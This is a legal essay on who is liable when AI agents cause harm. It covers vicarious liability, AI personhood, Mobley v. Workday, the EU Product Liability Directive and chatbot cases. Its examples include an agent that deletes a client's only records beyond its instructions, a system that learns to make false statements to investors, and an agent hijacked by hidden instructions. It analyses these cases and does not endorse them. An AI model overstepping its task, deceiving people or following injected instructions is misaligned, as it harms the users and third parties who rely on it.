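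Finally, the clerk must have been acting within the scope of her employment. This includes doing the assigned job badly, and usually includes doing it in a way the employer had forbidden. It does not include driving the firm's van across town on a private errand. An English judge in 1834 described an employee on such an errand as being on "a frolic of his own".

If the restaurant proves all this, the firm's own care is no defence. The usual justification is that the firm profits from the clerk's work and can spread the cost of her mistakes. The firm can also prevent some mistakes by running checks, and an outsider would never know if it skipped them.

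When a jury divides fault, the employer is liable for the employee's entire share as well as its own. Say the restaurant lost $100,000, and each defendant pays only for its own percentage. The jury assigns 10% to the restaurant for keeping no copies, 30% to the company that hosted the files for allowing instant deletion, 40% to the firm for having no second backup, and 20% to the clerk. The firm owes $60,000, which covers its own 40% and the clerk's 20%.

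If an AI agent made the same mistake, the jury could not assign it 20% of the blame, so it might divide that share among the others in proportion to their own. The firm would owe $50,000 and the host $37,500, and the restaurant would bear $12,500 itself. The firm would save $10,000 by replacing the clerk with software, at the expense of the other two. This result is the strongest argument for the stricter measure of blame leakage in the mock-juror experiment, which assumed that the deployer should absorb the AI's whole share.

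### Should a firm owe less for using software?

Ayres and Balkin, two Yale Law School professors, argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024) that nobody should get a lower duty of care by using an AI agent instead of a human one. Contract law already follows this principle. They cite a Connecticut statute under which two parties' electronic agents can make a binding contract even if no human knew about it. For example, if a business's software orders a thousand chairs, the business can't refuse them on the grounds that nobody approved the order.

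The principle also matters for safety, because a firm that pays less for an AI agent's mistakes than for a clerk's has a reason to switch to the agent even when the agent makes more mistakes.

The Law Commission describes a household robot that injures an infant while cleaning. Its makers had tested it thoroughly, it had never hurt anyone in a test, and nobody can work out what went wrong. If everyone took reasonable precautions, it may be that nobody is liable. If a cleaning company had supplied the robot, the parents would be worse off only because the company sent a machine instead of a person. Had a human cleaner carelessly injured the child, the company would have had to pay, however well it had trained her.

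An employer pays for harm a clerk causes even though it didn't control the clerk's upbringing or schooling. A deployer's objection that it didn't train the model and can't repair it is therefore weak. Vicarious liability also doesn't require charging everything to the deployer, which answers the stronger objection that a careless developer might escape liability. In the example above, the host still owed its own 30%, and a developer that sold a badly tested model would likewise owe its own share.

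### A wrong without a wrongdoer

Vicarious liability needs a wrong, and an agent that owes nobody a duty can't commit one. This matters mainly when the firm was careful, because the restaurant can sue a careless firm for its own negligence.

English law may offer a way around the obstacle in a few settings. According to Mishcon de Reya, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's final statement expands on non-delegable duties, which a defendant still owes after giving the work to somebody else. A hospital can owe its patients such a duty and could not end it by handing the work to software, though a court would still have to decide what counts as careless treatment by a machine. An ordinary bookkeeping firm probably owes its customers no such duty.

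Ayres and Balkin's more general answer is to judge AI agents by objective standards, which don't depend on what anyone was thinking, and to hold the people and organisations that use them liable. The law already judges people by such standards, so a bad driver is liable for a crash even if he was doing his best. Where a claim requires intent, the law could presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions.

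They defend this by arguing that the law considers a defendant's actual state of mind mostly to protect human freedom. In the United States, a public figure can win a defamation case only by proving that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. Without that rule, people might be afraid to criticise the powerful. A language model has no political liberty to protect, and the threat of a lawsuit can't frighten it into silence.

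This removes the problem of intent, but it leaves some doubt about whether a court should judge the firm's conduct or the agent's. If the court asks only whether the firm chose and ran the agent with reasonable care, a careful firm owes nothing, as under ordinary negligence law. To put the restaurant in the position it would have been in with a human clerk, the court has to compare the deletion with what a competent clerk would have done, and make even a careful firm pay if the agent fell short.

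Ayres and Balkin's principle about substitution seems to require the comparison with a clerk. But when they discuss false statements by language models, they reject the comparison with a journalist, because a model doesn't research and check a story before publishing it. They treat the model as a defectively designed product and hold its designers liable if they were negligent. So their best-developed example doesn't give the victim the claim she would have had against a careless journalist's employer.

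The comparison with a clerk is workable where people used to do the job. A court can ask whether a competent clerk would have erased the only backup without checking. Showing that the agent makes fewer mistakes overall than clerks do should not excuse the firm, since a driver with thirty clean years is still liable for running a red light. The comparison works less well for tasks no human ever did, such as ranking a million job applications overnight.

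Scope of employment would need adapting too. Software doesn't run personal errands, so a court would have to look at the task and the access the firm gave it. An agent that deletes originals while removing duplicates is doing its assigned job badly. An agent hijacked by an intruder's hidden instructions is more like an employee who has taken a bribe, and the restaurant would do better to argue that the firm's security was inadequate.

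Presuming an intention is riskier in criminal law. In another of the Law Commission's examples, a company lets an AI system write to investors without human review, and the system learns that false statements bring in more money. Making such statements knowingly or recklessly is a crime in the United Kingdom, but the company's staff may not have known about them or recognised the risk. Ayres and Balkin would require reasonable care from people who design and run such programs, even where a human defendant would have to be reckless or worse. That seems fair if the investors are suing for their money, but using it to convict the company of dishonesty has the same fault as the "should have known" standard in the Hawley–Murphy bill.

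### Using the agent's design as evidence

Anirban Mukherjee and Hannah Chang (2026) would also keep liability with humans. In *Operational Agency*, they propose that courts examine three observable features of an AI system: its pursuit of goals as a proxy for intent, its predictions as a proxy for foresight, and its safety design as a proxy for the standard of care. A diagram would then connect these features to the people and companies that shaped them. They call this a "permeable legal fiction", in which the court discusses the system as though it were an actor in order to see the human choices behind it.

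Their main example is an agent whose user asks for a report on market trends. The agent launches a swarm of smaller agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. Nobody can sue the agents, and the user asked for nothing illegal. The diagram would show who gave the agent the ability to launch others, who could have limited what they copied, and who decided not to.

In the bookkeeping case, the method would produce some useful questions. Did the developer train the agent to keep going until it freed enough space? Did anything in its output show that the files could not be recovered? Could the firm have switched on a confirmation step? Depending on the answers, different companies might be responsible.

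The proxy for intent is the least convincing part of the method. An agent's persistence in freeing up storage doesn't indicate that anyone wanted the restaurant's invoices deleted. It is better evidence of foreseeability, because a developer that rewards persistence should expect its agent to push past obstacles. If everyone was careful, the method can only confirm that, and it doesn't create the vicarious liability that the restaurant would have had if a clerk had been careless.

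### Mobley v. Workday

The plaintiff in *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley, is a Black man over forty with a disability. He applied for more than a hundred jobs with companies that used Workday's applicant-screening platform, and all of them rejected him, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday but not the employers. Federal discrimination laws define an employer to include "any agent" of an employer, and he argued that the companies had made Workday their agent by handing it part of the hiring process. His argument was about the company, although news reports sometimes describe the case as being about whether software can be an employer's agent.

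Judge Rita Lin let this theory proceed in July 2024, in an order summarised in Midpage's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024). She dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination because Mobley had not alleged facts showing intent, but she let his claims of disparate impact go ahead. Such claims concern practices that disadvantage a protected group, whatever anyone intended, so they are a working example of the kind of objective standard that Ayres and Balkin favour. Workforce Bulletin quotes Lin as writing that distinguishing software decision-makers from human ones "would potentially gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era".

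The agent in this theory is Workday, a company that can hire lawyers and pay damages. The software is the tool Workday allegedly uses to screen applicants for its customers. Mobley wants Workday to pay for its own wrongs, so this is not vicarious liability, which would make the employers pay for them. In June 2026 Lin accepted the same reasoning under California law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that she rejected Workday's argument that its liability must depend on its customers' liability.

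The software's opacity is a problem for the theory because an agent, in the legal sense, acts subject to its principal's control, and employers can't inspect Workday's decision rules. Cheng-chi Chang answers that employers keep enough control because they can cancel the contract, switch features off, audit the results and overrule individual decisions. He adds that a principal need not control an agent's professional judgement, just as a company can't dictate the legal opinion of a lawyer it hires. Chang still wouldn't count a vendor as an agent if it only supplies a database and doesn't score anyone.

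Workday's defence attributes the rejections to human recruiters at other companies, not to its AI acting alone. In ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, a spokesperson says that the company's tools don't make hiring decisions and that customers "maintain full control of their hiring process". If those employers trusted the software's recommendations, they and Workday could each blame the other.

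The case is still far from a verdict. In May 2025 Lin let people aged 40 and over join a nationwide age-discrimination claim, although Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that this required meeting only a lenient standard. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that in July 2026 she refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling on age claims. More than 15,000 people had joined the nationwide claim by 10 November, when Workday asked her to break up the group and to reject wider class actions on race, sex, age and disability. She will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

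According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues there is no evidence its AI scored most of these applicants. It says applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. But most job applications end in rejection or silence anyway, so this point would be strong only if the rejection rates were the same. Outsiders can't use Workday's own bias tests to settle the matter, because the judge ruled in June that attorney-client privilege protects the tests.

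Even a win for Mobley would not help the restaurant much, because the words "any agent" come from discrimination statutes and negligence law has no equivalent definition. But the case could establish that a developer that does part of its customers' work through software is more than a supplier of tools.

### Electronic persons

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to examine several ways of dealing with damage caused by robots, including compulsory insurance, a compensation fund and a register. The last option was to give at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots the legal status of "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they caused.

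The resolution did not bind the Commission, which never proposed the new status. In 2018 more than 150 experts in law, robotics and ethics signed an open letter against the idea. They argued that it overestimated what robots could do, and that robots could not be given the legal status of companies because people represent and direct a company. By 2020 the Parliament wanted any new liability law to start by making clear that AI systems have no legal personality.

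Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant made the main objection to legal personhood in *Of, For, and by the People* (2017). They accepted that a legislature could make a robot a legal person, but warned that people would use such robots to protect themselves from liability. If the bookkeeping agent were legally separate from the firm and had no assets, the restaurant could win its case but collect no money.

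This has happened with legal persons unrelated to AI. The International Tin Council, which governments had set up to support the price of tin, ran out of money in 1985 owing hundreds of millions of pounds. English courts held that its member governments didn't have to pay its debts, because the council was a separate legal person. Its creditors eventually settled for a fraction of what they had lost.

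### What companies have that software lacks

The law already limits shareholders' liability. If a company fails, they normally lose only what they invested, and a person the company injured may not be compensated. Legislators accept this because it encourages investment, so it would be inconsistent to reject AI personhood merely because it limits somebody's liability.

But people still run an incorporated business. An employee who carelessly injures someone is personally liable even if she was working for a company, and a court can question managers. In a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan observes that nonhuman legal persons have worked through human officeholders for two thousand years. Her examples include Roman associations, Hindu idols and rivers. A court can find, question and replace these officeholders. She argues that an AI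 agent reverses this arrangement because it can act in the world but may have no identifiable human who answers for it.

Defenders of AI personhood reply that the law could give the system money as well as duties. Turner treats legal personality as a bundle of rights and obligations that need not make AI resemble a human. He suggests that a useful scheme would let AI systems hold assets and would require some way to identify or register the systems. Compulsory insurance could serve the same purpose as assets.

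How much a victim could recover would then depend almost entirely on that amount. In 1966 New York's highest court considered whether a man who owned ten taxi companies was personally liable after one of their cabs badly injured a pedestrian. Each company had two cabs and carried the minimum insurance of $10,000 per cab. The court refused to make the owner pay personally on the facts the pedestrian had alleged, although he had apparently split up the business to keep its assets out of reach. A deployer could do the same with AI agents at much lower cost, by running each job through a new agent with the smallest permitted policy.

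Under Roman law, as Mukherjee and Chang recount, enslaved people had no legal personality, but a master could give one of them a fund to manage. Creditors could sue the master up to the value of the fund, or for the full amount if he had ordered the transaction. A modern legislature could copy this financial arrangement without making AI agents legal persons, by requiring a deposit for each high-risk agent and letting victims claim against it. It could also lift the limit on liability for a deployer that had ordered the harmful act.

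### Recent arguments for a limited status

Leibo and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, want to separate the rights and duties that make up legal personhood. A legislature could then make an AI system subject to sanctions without giving it a vote, and let it make contracts without deciding whether it is conscious. They compare this with property law, in which someone may have a right to use land but not to sell it. Above all, they want the system to have a registered identity through which people can find it and impose consequences on it.

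These researchers work for a developer, which has an interest in the question because it could benefit if plaintiffs sued its products instead of the company. But they mainly have in mind long-running agents with no owner, or none that anyone can identify, which excludes nearly every incident described so far. Their comparison with seizing a ship is also weaker than it first appears, because a ship is valuable and its owner can't duplicate it, whereas someone can copy an agent in minutes and carry on with the copy. A court order would have to reach the agent's money or computing power, because seizing the software would achieve little.

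In a 2025 discussion paper, the Law Commission called legal personality for AI a "perhaps radical" option, according to Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises “radical” option of granting AI legal personality*. The Commission made no proposals for reform and thought current systems may not be advanced enough to justify legal personality. But it saw reason to discuss the idea now, because much more capable systems may arrive soon.

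The commission's list of advantages included filling gaps in liability and encouraging innovation by separating developers from liability. Its list of dangers included AI systems becoming "liability shields", according to the law firm Wiggin. Encouraging innovation in this way and shielding developers are largely the same effect, since separation encourages a developer to take risks because somebody else will bear part of the loss. Unless the system has money of its own, the victim will bear that part. The commission also recognised that letting AI systems hold funds would be complicated.

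Gervais and Nay think that attributing an AI's conduct to humans and companies can have the practical effects of legal personhood without its moral complications. As the law firm Jones Walker explains, they separate whether something is a legal person from how the law assigns intent and responsibility for what it does. A court could therefore decide that a company's AI agent was careless in deleting something and attribute that carelessness to the company. That would remove the obstacle to vicarious liability. Judges might hesitate to take that step by themselves, but a legislature could do it with a one-sentence provision.

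### States that rule personhood out

Some American states have already ruled out legal personhood for AI. Mukherjee and Chang cite a 2022 Idaho law, under which artificial intelligence "shall not be granted personhood", and a similar 2024 Utah law. Both laws also deny personhood to animals and parts of the natural environment. Personhood for nature was a practical question because New Zealand had made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017, in recognition of its place in Māori life.

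These laws stop deployers from shifting liability to the AI, but they don't make anyone else liable. They might even help a deployer slightly, because a statute confirming that AI is not a person gives the deployer's lawyer another argument that the AI committed no wrong for which the deployer could be vicariously liable. The Missouri bill described earlier avoids this problem because it would also make the owner or user responsible for the harm, and a state that wants to keep humans liable needs both provisions.

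### When fault on the system would help a victim

Suppose the firm can afford to pay, and a court finds that the agent alone was at fault for the restaurant's $100,000 loss. The amount the restaurant recovers depends on the legal consequences of that finding.

| Legal arrangement | What the restaurant collects | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| The firm answers for the agent as it would for a clerk | $100,000 | The firm |
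| The agent is a separate legal person with no assets | Nothing | The restaurant |
| The agent is a separate legal person with $30,000 of insurance | $30,000 | The insurer and the restaurant |
| The agent has the same insurance, and the firm owes whatever it does not cover | $100,000 | The insurer and the firm |

Placing fault on the system compensates victims only if the system is insured before the harm happens, for enough to cover the damage it could plausibly do. A fixed minimum amount of coverage would be too low for an agent that can erase a hospital's records and needlessly high for one that sorts holiday photographs. If the insurance falls short, a solvent deployer should be liable for the rest.

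Making an AI agent pay damages deters future harm only if the loss falls on the people who design it or set its permissions, since they can make it safer. Insurance can provide this deterrence if the insurer charges more for agents that can delete files without approval, but not if every deployer pays the same premium. The deployer and developer must also remain liable for their own negligence. Otherwise, either could save money by leaving out a safeguard and shifting liability to the agent.

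When these conditions hold and the deployer is solvent, making the agent a legal person does not increase what the restaurant receives. Personhood could matter if the deployer has died or disappeared and the agent still has money. Even then, a legislature could instead let victims claim directly against a deposit, which the deployer would have to pay before the agent started work.

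## Product liability and the developer

An insurer or a deposit fund could pay the restaurant without anyone asking why the agent deleted six years of records. The cause does matter in a product liability case, but the court looks for it in the agent itself. To win a negligence case against the developer, the restaurant has to show carelessness, such as a skipped test. In a product liability case it has to show that the developer sold a defective product, and a developer that took great care can still lose. A lawyer who tells the court that the agent acted on its own is therefore describing the product's behavior, which is the issue at trial.

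### Three kinds of defect

American law recognises three kinds of product defect. A manufacturing defect occurs when a single item departs from its maker's own design, like a bottle with a hairline crack. The maker is liable for the resulting injury however careful its inspections were. Software rarely has manufacturing defects because its copies are identical. A corrupted file of model weights would qualify, but the bookkeeping agent was probably running the same model as every other customer's agent.

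A lawyer could try to argue that nearly every misbehaving agent has a manufacturing defect. Some developers publish descriptions of how they want their models to behave, and if such a description is the design, a model that deletes more than its user asked departs from it. The developer would answer that the design is the training method and the resulting weights, which the agent matches exactly. The developer probably has the better argument, since nobody can check a neural network against a written description the way an inspector checks a bottle against a drawing.

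A design defect makes the whole product line unsafe, and courts have two main tests for it. Under the consumer-expectation test, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary user would expect. Someone who asks an agent to remove duplicates expects to keep one copy of everything, so the bookkeeping agent fails the test. The test works less well where ordinary people have no settled expectations. In a 1994 car case, California's Supreme Court restricted it to products whose everyday use lets people judge how safe they should be, and few people know how often a reasonably safe agent would misread an ambiguous folder name. Users may also come to expect less safety if agents wipe databases every month and newspapers report it, and products with the worst reputations would then pass the test most easily.

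The risk-utility test compares the product with a reasonable alternative design. Suppose customers run the agent on a million clean-up jobs a year, and one job in 100,000 destroys records worth $100,000, for a total loss of $1 million a year. A version that asked for confirmation before any permanent deletion would prevent, say, $800,000 of that loss. If each job needs one confirmation, which takes twenty seconds of a worker's time and costs 20 cents, the safer version adds $200,000 a year in costs. On these invented figures, the original design is defective. But if the restaurant's expert proposed an agent that asked fifty times per job, the added cost would be $10 million a year and the developer would win.

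A claimant can fairly easily describe an alternative design that adds a confirmation step or a 48-hour delay like the one Railway added after the PocketOS incident. It is much harder to describe a different way of training the model that would have made it less likely to go too far, and to prove that this would have worked. A claim against the company that assembled the agent is therefore easier to make than one against the company that only trained the model. California makes the claimant's task easier. Since a 1978 case, once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the maker has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

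A product has a warning defect if its maker failed to tell users about a foreseeable risk that a reasonable warning would have reduced. The developer could have warned the bookkeeping firm that the agent sometimes deletes more than it should, and that the firm should keep a backup the agent can't access. A general notice that AI can make mistakes would do little, because the firm couldn't learn from it which permission to switch off. Even a good warning doesn't excuse a bad design if the developer could have removed the danger cheaply.

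### How autonomy becomes evidence of a defect

A product can be autonomous without being defective. A car that changes lanes well by itself is doing what its buyer paid for. Autonomy counts against the maker when the product, acting on its own, does something harmful that the owner never asked for. So a developer that proves nobody told the agent to delete the originals has proved part of the restaurant's case. If the developer adds that nobody could have predicted the deletion, the restaurant's lawyer can ask why it sold such an unpredictable product for work on people's only copies.

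The restaurant also does not always have to explain what happened inside the model. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that if an autonomous vehicle runs a red light, a court can reasonably infer fault from the circumstances, without detailed access to the underlying data. Fault is easier to infer in her example because everyone knows what a car should do at a red light. The restaurant would first have to establish what "remove the duplicates" required.

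European legislators have written this view of autonomy into law. According to recital 32 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), a company whose product can "develop unexpected behaviour" remains liable for any harm that results. Matthias, by contrast, thought the maker of a learning lift could not be liable for what the lift learned. Recitals explain the purpose of a directive's articles and don't bind courts on their own, but Article 7 is binding. It defines a defective product as one that lacks the safety people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts must consider the effect of any ability to go on learning after release.

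The "entitled to expect" standard is better than one based on what people actually expect, because a run of bad products doesn't lower it. Under recital 31, a maker also cannot avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect.

### Which software the directive reaches, and when

The directive replaces a 1985 law under which lawyers disputed whether software was a product. Article 4 lists software as a product, and the recitals extend this to software used through the cloud and treat the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. Information is not a product, so a reader cannot claim under the directive for an error in an e-book. It is not yet clear whether a chatbot's advice counts as information, as a developer would argue, or as the software performing badly, as an injured user would.

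The new rules apply to products that reach the EU market, or enter service there, after 8 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 changed the date from 9 December, which would have left products launched that day under neither law. Agents already on sale stay under the 1985 rules. But under recital 40, a product substantially modified by a software update or by an AI system's continuous learning is treated as launched when the change is made. A major update in 2027 may therefore bring an older agent under the new law.

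A directive binds governments, so an injured person normally needs a national statute to sue a company. Many countries are late in passing one. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, twelve states had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Germany's parliament followed in October with a law that covers apps, cloud services and AI from 9 December, as Nicolas (2026) reports in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*. Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December, according to Januschewsky (2026) in *Neue Produkthaftung*. Meanwhile, Austrian courts can interpret the old statute in the light of the directive, but only as far as its wording allows.

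### When a deployer counts as a manufacturer

The directive places strict liability mainly on manufacturers, and a deployer that buys a finished agent and uses it is not a manufacturer. The directive does not make software itself liable, despite Januschewsky's headline that software and AI "haften" (are liable). Nor does it make every company using AI strictly liable, which is a common misreading. In the bookkeeping example, the firm's position depends on what it did with the agent.

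| What the bookkeeping firm did | Its position under the directive |
|---|---|
| Bought a finished agent in the EU and chose among the settings on offer | Not liable as a manufacturer |
| Sold the agent under its own name | Manufacturer |
| Built an agent on another company's model for its own business | Manufacturer |
| Retrained the agent for a riskier job that the developer had not foreseen, then used or sold it | Probably liable as a manufacturer |
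| Was the first to supply a foreign developer's agent in the EU | Liable as an importer |
| Resold another company's agent under that company's name | Distributor, liable if it fails to name its supplier or a responsible EU company within a month of a victim's request |

A tax adviser who drafts letters with ChatGPT does not become a manufacturer, as Januschewsky, a software developer, rightly says. But a business that builds a tool only for itself may become one. Article 4 counts anyone who develops a product for their own use as a manufacturer, and a product can enter service without going on sale. Januschewsky considers home-made tools that nobody else uses safe because they never reach the market, and many companies that assemble agents in-house may make the same mistake.

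The retraining case depends on the definition of a substantial modification. Where product safety rules set no threshold, the change must alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee. It must also create a new hazard, change the nature of an existing one or increase the risk. Giving the agent access to one more folder would hardly qualify, but adapting a customer-service agent to recommend doses of medicine almost certainly would. The modifier can still avoid liability by proving that the defect was in a part it did not change.

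If a defective model is a component of somebody else's agent and makes that agent defective, the injured person can sue both the agent's maker and the model's developer for the whole loss. The two then settle their shares between themselves. A large company that buys software from a small one can agree in advance not to claim the money back from the small one. However, Covington (2025), a law firm that tracks the national drafts, noted in August 2026 that Germany and Slovakia had left this rule out.

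### Evidence that only the developer has

The claimant still has to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them. An injured person can rarely do this alone, because the AI developer holds the test results and logs. Article 9 therefore lets a claimant with a plausible case ask the court to order the developer to disclose evidence. The order must be proportionate and protect trade secrets, but under recital 42 it can require the developer to compile new documents from its records. If the developer fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective.

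Under Article 10, a court also presumes a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage. The recital's example is a glass bottle that explodes. Once the claimant has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if such a defect typically causes that kind of damage.

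The last presumption matters most for AI. Even after disclosure, it may be excessively difficult to prove why a model behaved as it did. If it is, the claimant need only show that the product was likely defective, or that the defect likely caused the harm, and the court presumes that it was so. She need not explain how the AI system works or how its workings make her case harder. The maker can rebut each of these presumptions, and recital 48 says the aim is to avoid reversing the burden of proof altogether.

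In the Law Commission's example, a household robot injures an infant although its makers had tested it thoroughly. The parents might have no claim in negligence, but under the directive they could point to an obvious malfunction during ordinary cleaning. The makers' careful testing would not be a defence unless it helped them prove that the robot was not defective. If a cleaning company had sent an unmodified robot made by someone else, the directive would let the parents sue the maker and leave any claim against the cleaning company to national law.

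Reed Smith says the last presumption may be easier to obtain in Finland and Sweden, whose draft laws word the difficulty requirement less strictly. The firm thinks courts may have to decide whether this is allowed, because Article 3 forbids national rules stricter or more lenient than the directive's unless the directive provides otherwise.

### The defences left to the maker

A maker of ordinary goods can defend itself by proving that the defect probably arose after the sale. Article 11 removes this defence where the defect comes from software within the manufacturer's control or from a missing safety update, so an AI developer usually can't use it. Control includes the ability to send updates. A developer that runs its model in the cloud keeps control for as long as it offers the service, so it can't avoid liability by showing that the defect came from a later change to the model.

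The developer can still use the development-risk defence, which comes closest to the claim that nobody could have foreseen the harm. It must prove that nobody could have discovered the defect, even with the most advanced knowledge available anywhere. Its own ignorance is irrelevant. If the developer still controls the product after launch, the test covers that period too, so new research can defeat the defence while the agent is in use. In late 2026, a developer could hardly argue that nobody could have discovered that agents sometimes exceed their instructions. Most of the national laws that Covington surveyed keep this defence, but Finland has long excluded it.

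Under Article 13, if a defective product and a third party together cause the damage, the maker still owes the victim the full amount. If a hacker exploited a flaw in a developer's agent, for example, the developer could not subtract the hacker's share. The victim's own fault can reduce the award, for example if she ignored a security update. In terms of the mock-juror experiment, shifting blame from the AI to the user would not reduce the victim's award, but shifting it to the victim could.

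Many people who lose something to an AI system will have no claim at all, however, because the directive covers only some kinds of harm:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm;
- damage to property, unless the owner used it only for work;
- destruction or corruption of data that nobody used for professional purposes.

Only human beings can claim, along with those who act for them or take over their rights. The restaurant's invoices are professional data, so the restaurant would recover nothing. If the agent had also wiped a separate private drive holding the owner's family photographs, she could claim the cost of restoring them. The recitals also exclude purely financial loss, invasions of privacy and discrimination. The deaths in Tempe and Key Largo were kinds of harm that are covered, but the harms involving Moffatt's air fare, PocketOS's bookings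 and Mobley's job applications were not.

This limits what the directive can do about agents that handle money. Article 15 forbids contracts that exclude a maker's liability to an injured person, but it covers only liability that the directive creates. As ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out, a company that sells an agent under its own brand will be strictly liable for injuries but not for lost money. ActuIA contrasts this with JPMorgan, which leaves the client to bear losses caused by an AI agent.

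### The European proposal that failed

In September 2022 the European Commission had proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have covered deployers as well as makers. Claimants would still have had to prove fault, but the directive would have made it easier to link that fault to the AI's output. A court would have presumed the link if the claimant proved three things: the defendant had broken a legal duty meant to prevent this kind of damage, the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the output, and the output had caused the damage. The defendant could then have tried to disprove the link. For AI outside the EU's high-risk category, the presumption would have applied only if the court thought the link excessively difficult to prove.

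If the bookkeeping firm had broken a legal duty to supervise its agent, the restaurant would have had to show the breach, the loss, and that better supervision would plausibly have made a difference. It would not have had to prove that a supervisor would actually have stopped the deletion. This would have made the restaurant's claim easier to prove, but a firm that had broken no duty would still have owed nothing.

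The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and completed the withdrawal that October. Some industry groups had argued that the reform of product liability made a second law unnecessary. That argument is fair for injuries from defective products but weak for careless deployers or lost business records, which the reformed law mostly doesn't cover. Recent incidents with AI agents have revived the question. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist member of the European Parliament, discusses the gaps left by the withdrawal and the case for a new European approach. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of the Parliament's centrist majority disagree about bringing such rules back.

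### Is an AI system a product in the United States?

American courts have no general statute like Article 4, and have traditionally thought of a product as something tangible. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a strict liability claim by two people who had relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, eaten poisonous ones and needed liver transplants. The court held that the ideas in a book are not a product, but added that software that fails to do what it was designed to do might be one.

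Judge Anne Conway drew a similar line in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the Florida case in which a judge first let such claims against a chatbot company proceed. Megan Garcia sued after her fourteen-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself following months of conversations with the company's chatbots. In May 2025 Conway treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the alleged failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in the conversations. She declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. She also let Garcia pursue Google on the theory that it had supplied a component.

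The line between design and expression is hard to apply to a chatbot, because much of its design shows only in what it writes. A missing age check is plainly a matter of design. A tendency to encourage a teenager's despair is also a matter of design, but it appears in the chatbot's words. The line is easier to apply to the bookkeeping agent, because deleting a file expresses nothing. The question did not arise in *Benavides v. Tesla*, because a car is a product whatever software it runs.

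The companies agreed to settle with Garcia in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective and no appeal court reviewed the ruling. Other judges may follow the ruling's reasoning but don't have to. They will have opportunities to do so, since Axios counts a dozen suits alleging that OpenAI's ChatGPT contributed to deaths, mental distress and public danger. California's AB 316 bars the autonomy defence but doesn't determine what counts as a product, so it will not settle these disputes.

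Congress could classify AI systems as products by passing the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced in September 2025. The bill would let injured people sue developers in federal court over an unreasonable design, inadequate warnings, a broken express promise or an unreasonably dangerous defect. A deployer would be liable mainly if it had substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. Like the European directive, the bill would make the developer the usual defendant, although some claims would require proof that the developer failed to take reasonable care.

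Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would instead shift liability away from developers. Under its safe harbour, a developer that published technical documentation about its model would be immune from civil claims over the model's errors when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, used the model to serve a client. Developers would lose this protection for recklessness or deliberate misconduct. If the bookkeeper were a licensed accountant, she would carry the risk of errors caused by a developer's carelessness. That might be tolerable if she could learn from the documentation which errors to expect, but she still couldn't fix the model.

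Neither bill has become law. In its 2026 survey, Axios named the Take It Down Act, which deals with intimate images published without consent, as the main federal statute specific to AI so far.

### The developers' objections

Developers of general-purpose models object that they cannot test a product for every use that customers might find. A brake manufacturer knows what its brakes are for, but customers may use a language model to draft wedding speeches or run a warehouse. Under European law, courts consider reasonably foreseeable use, which includes file management if the developer advertises an agent that manages files. A component maker also escapes liability if the fault lay in the design of the larger product. It can still be unclear which company is at fault. A model's tendency to press on past obstacles may be useful for debugging code but dangerous when the model is connected to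 an infusion pump, and the model's developer and the company that connected it to the pump may each blame the other.

Another objection is that a developer shouldn't have to insure the public against every criminal who uses its model, any more than a maker of kitchen knives does. The directive doesn't require this, because abuse alone doesn't make a product defective. But the recitals count some misuse as foreseeable, such as when a machine operator loses concentration. A developer that knows users approve requests without reading them should design for those users.

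Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and once a company has taken a copy, the developer may be unable to monitor it, update it or switch it off. Axios asks who should pay when a business's agent, built on a cloud-hosted open model, damages another company. Under the EU's product liability directive, the business that built the agent is its manufacturer, even if it got the model free, but the directive doesn't cover harm to a company.

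The model's developer may be exempt. The directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so a student who posts a small model online is probably exempt. A company that gives its weights away to attract customers to a paid service has a weaker claim to the exemption, because supply can be commercial even when it is free. It is also unclear whether open weights count as open source. The recitals describe software whose source code is openly shared and which anyone may freely use, modify and redistribute, but some model licences restrict these freedoms.

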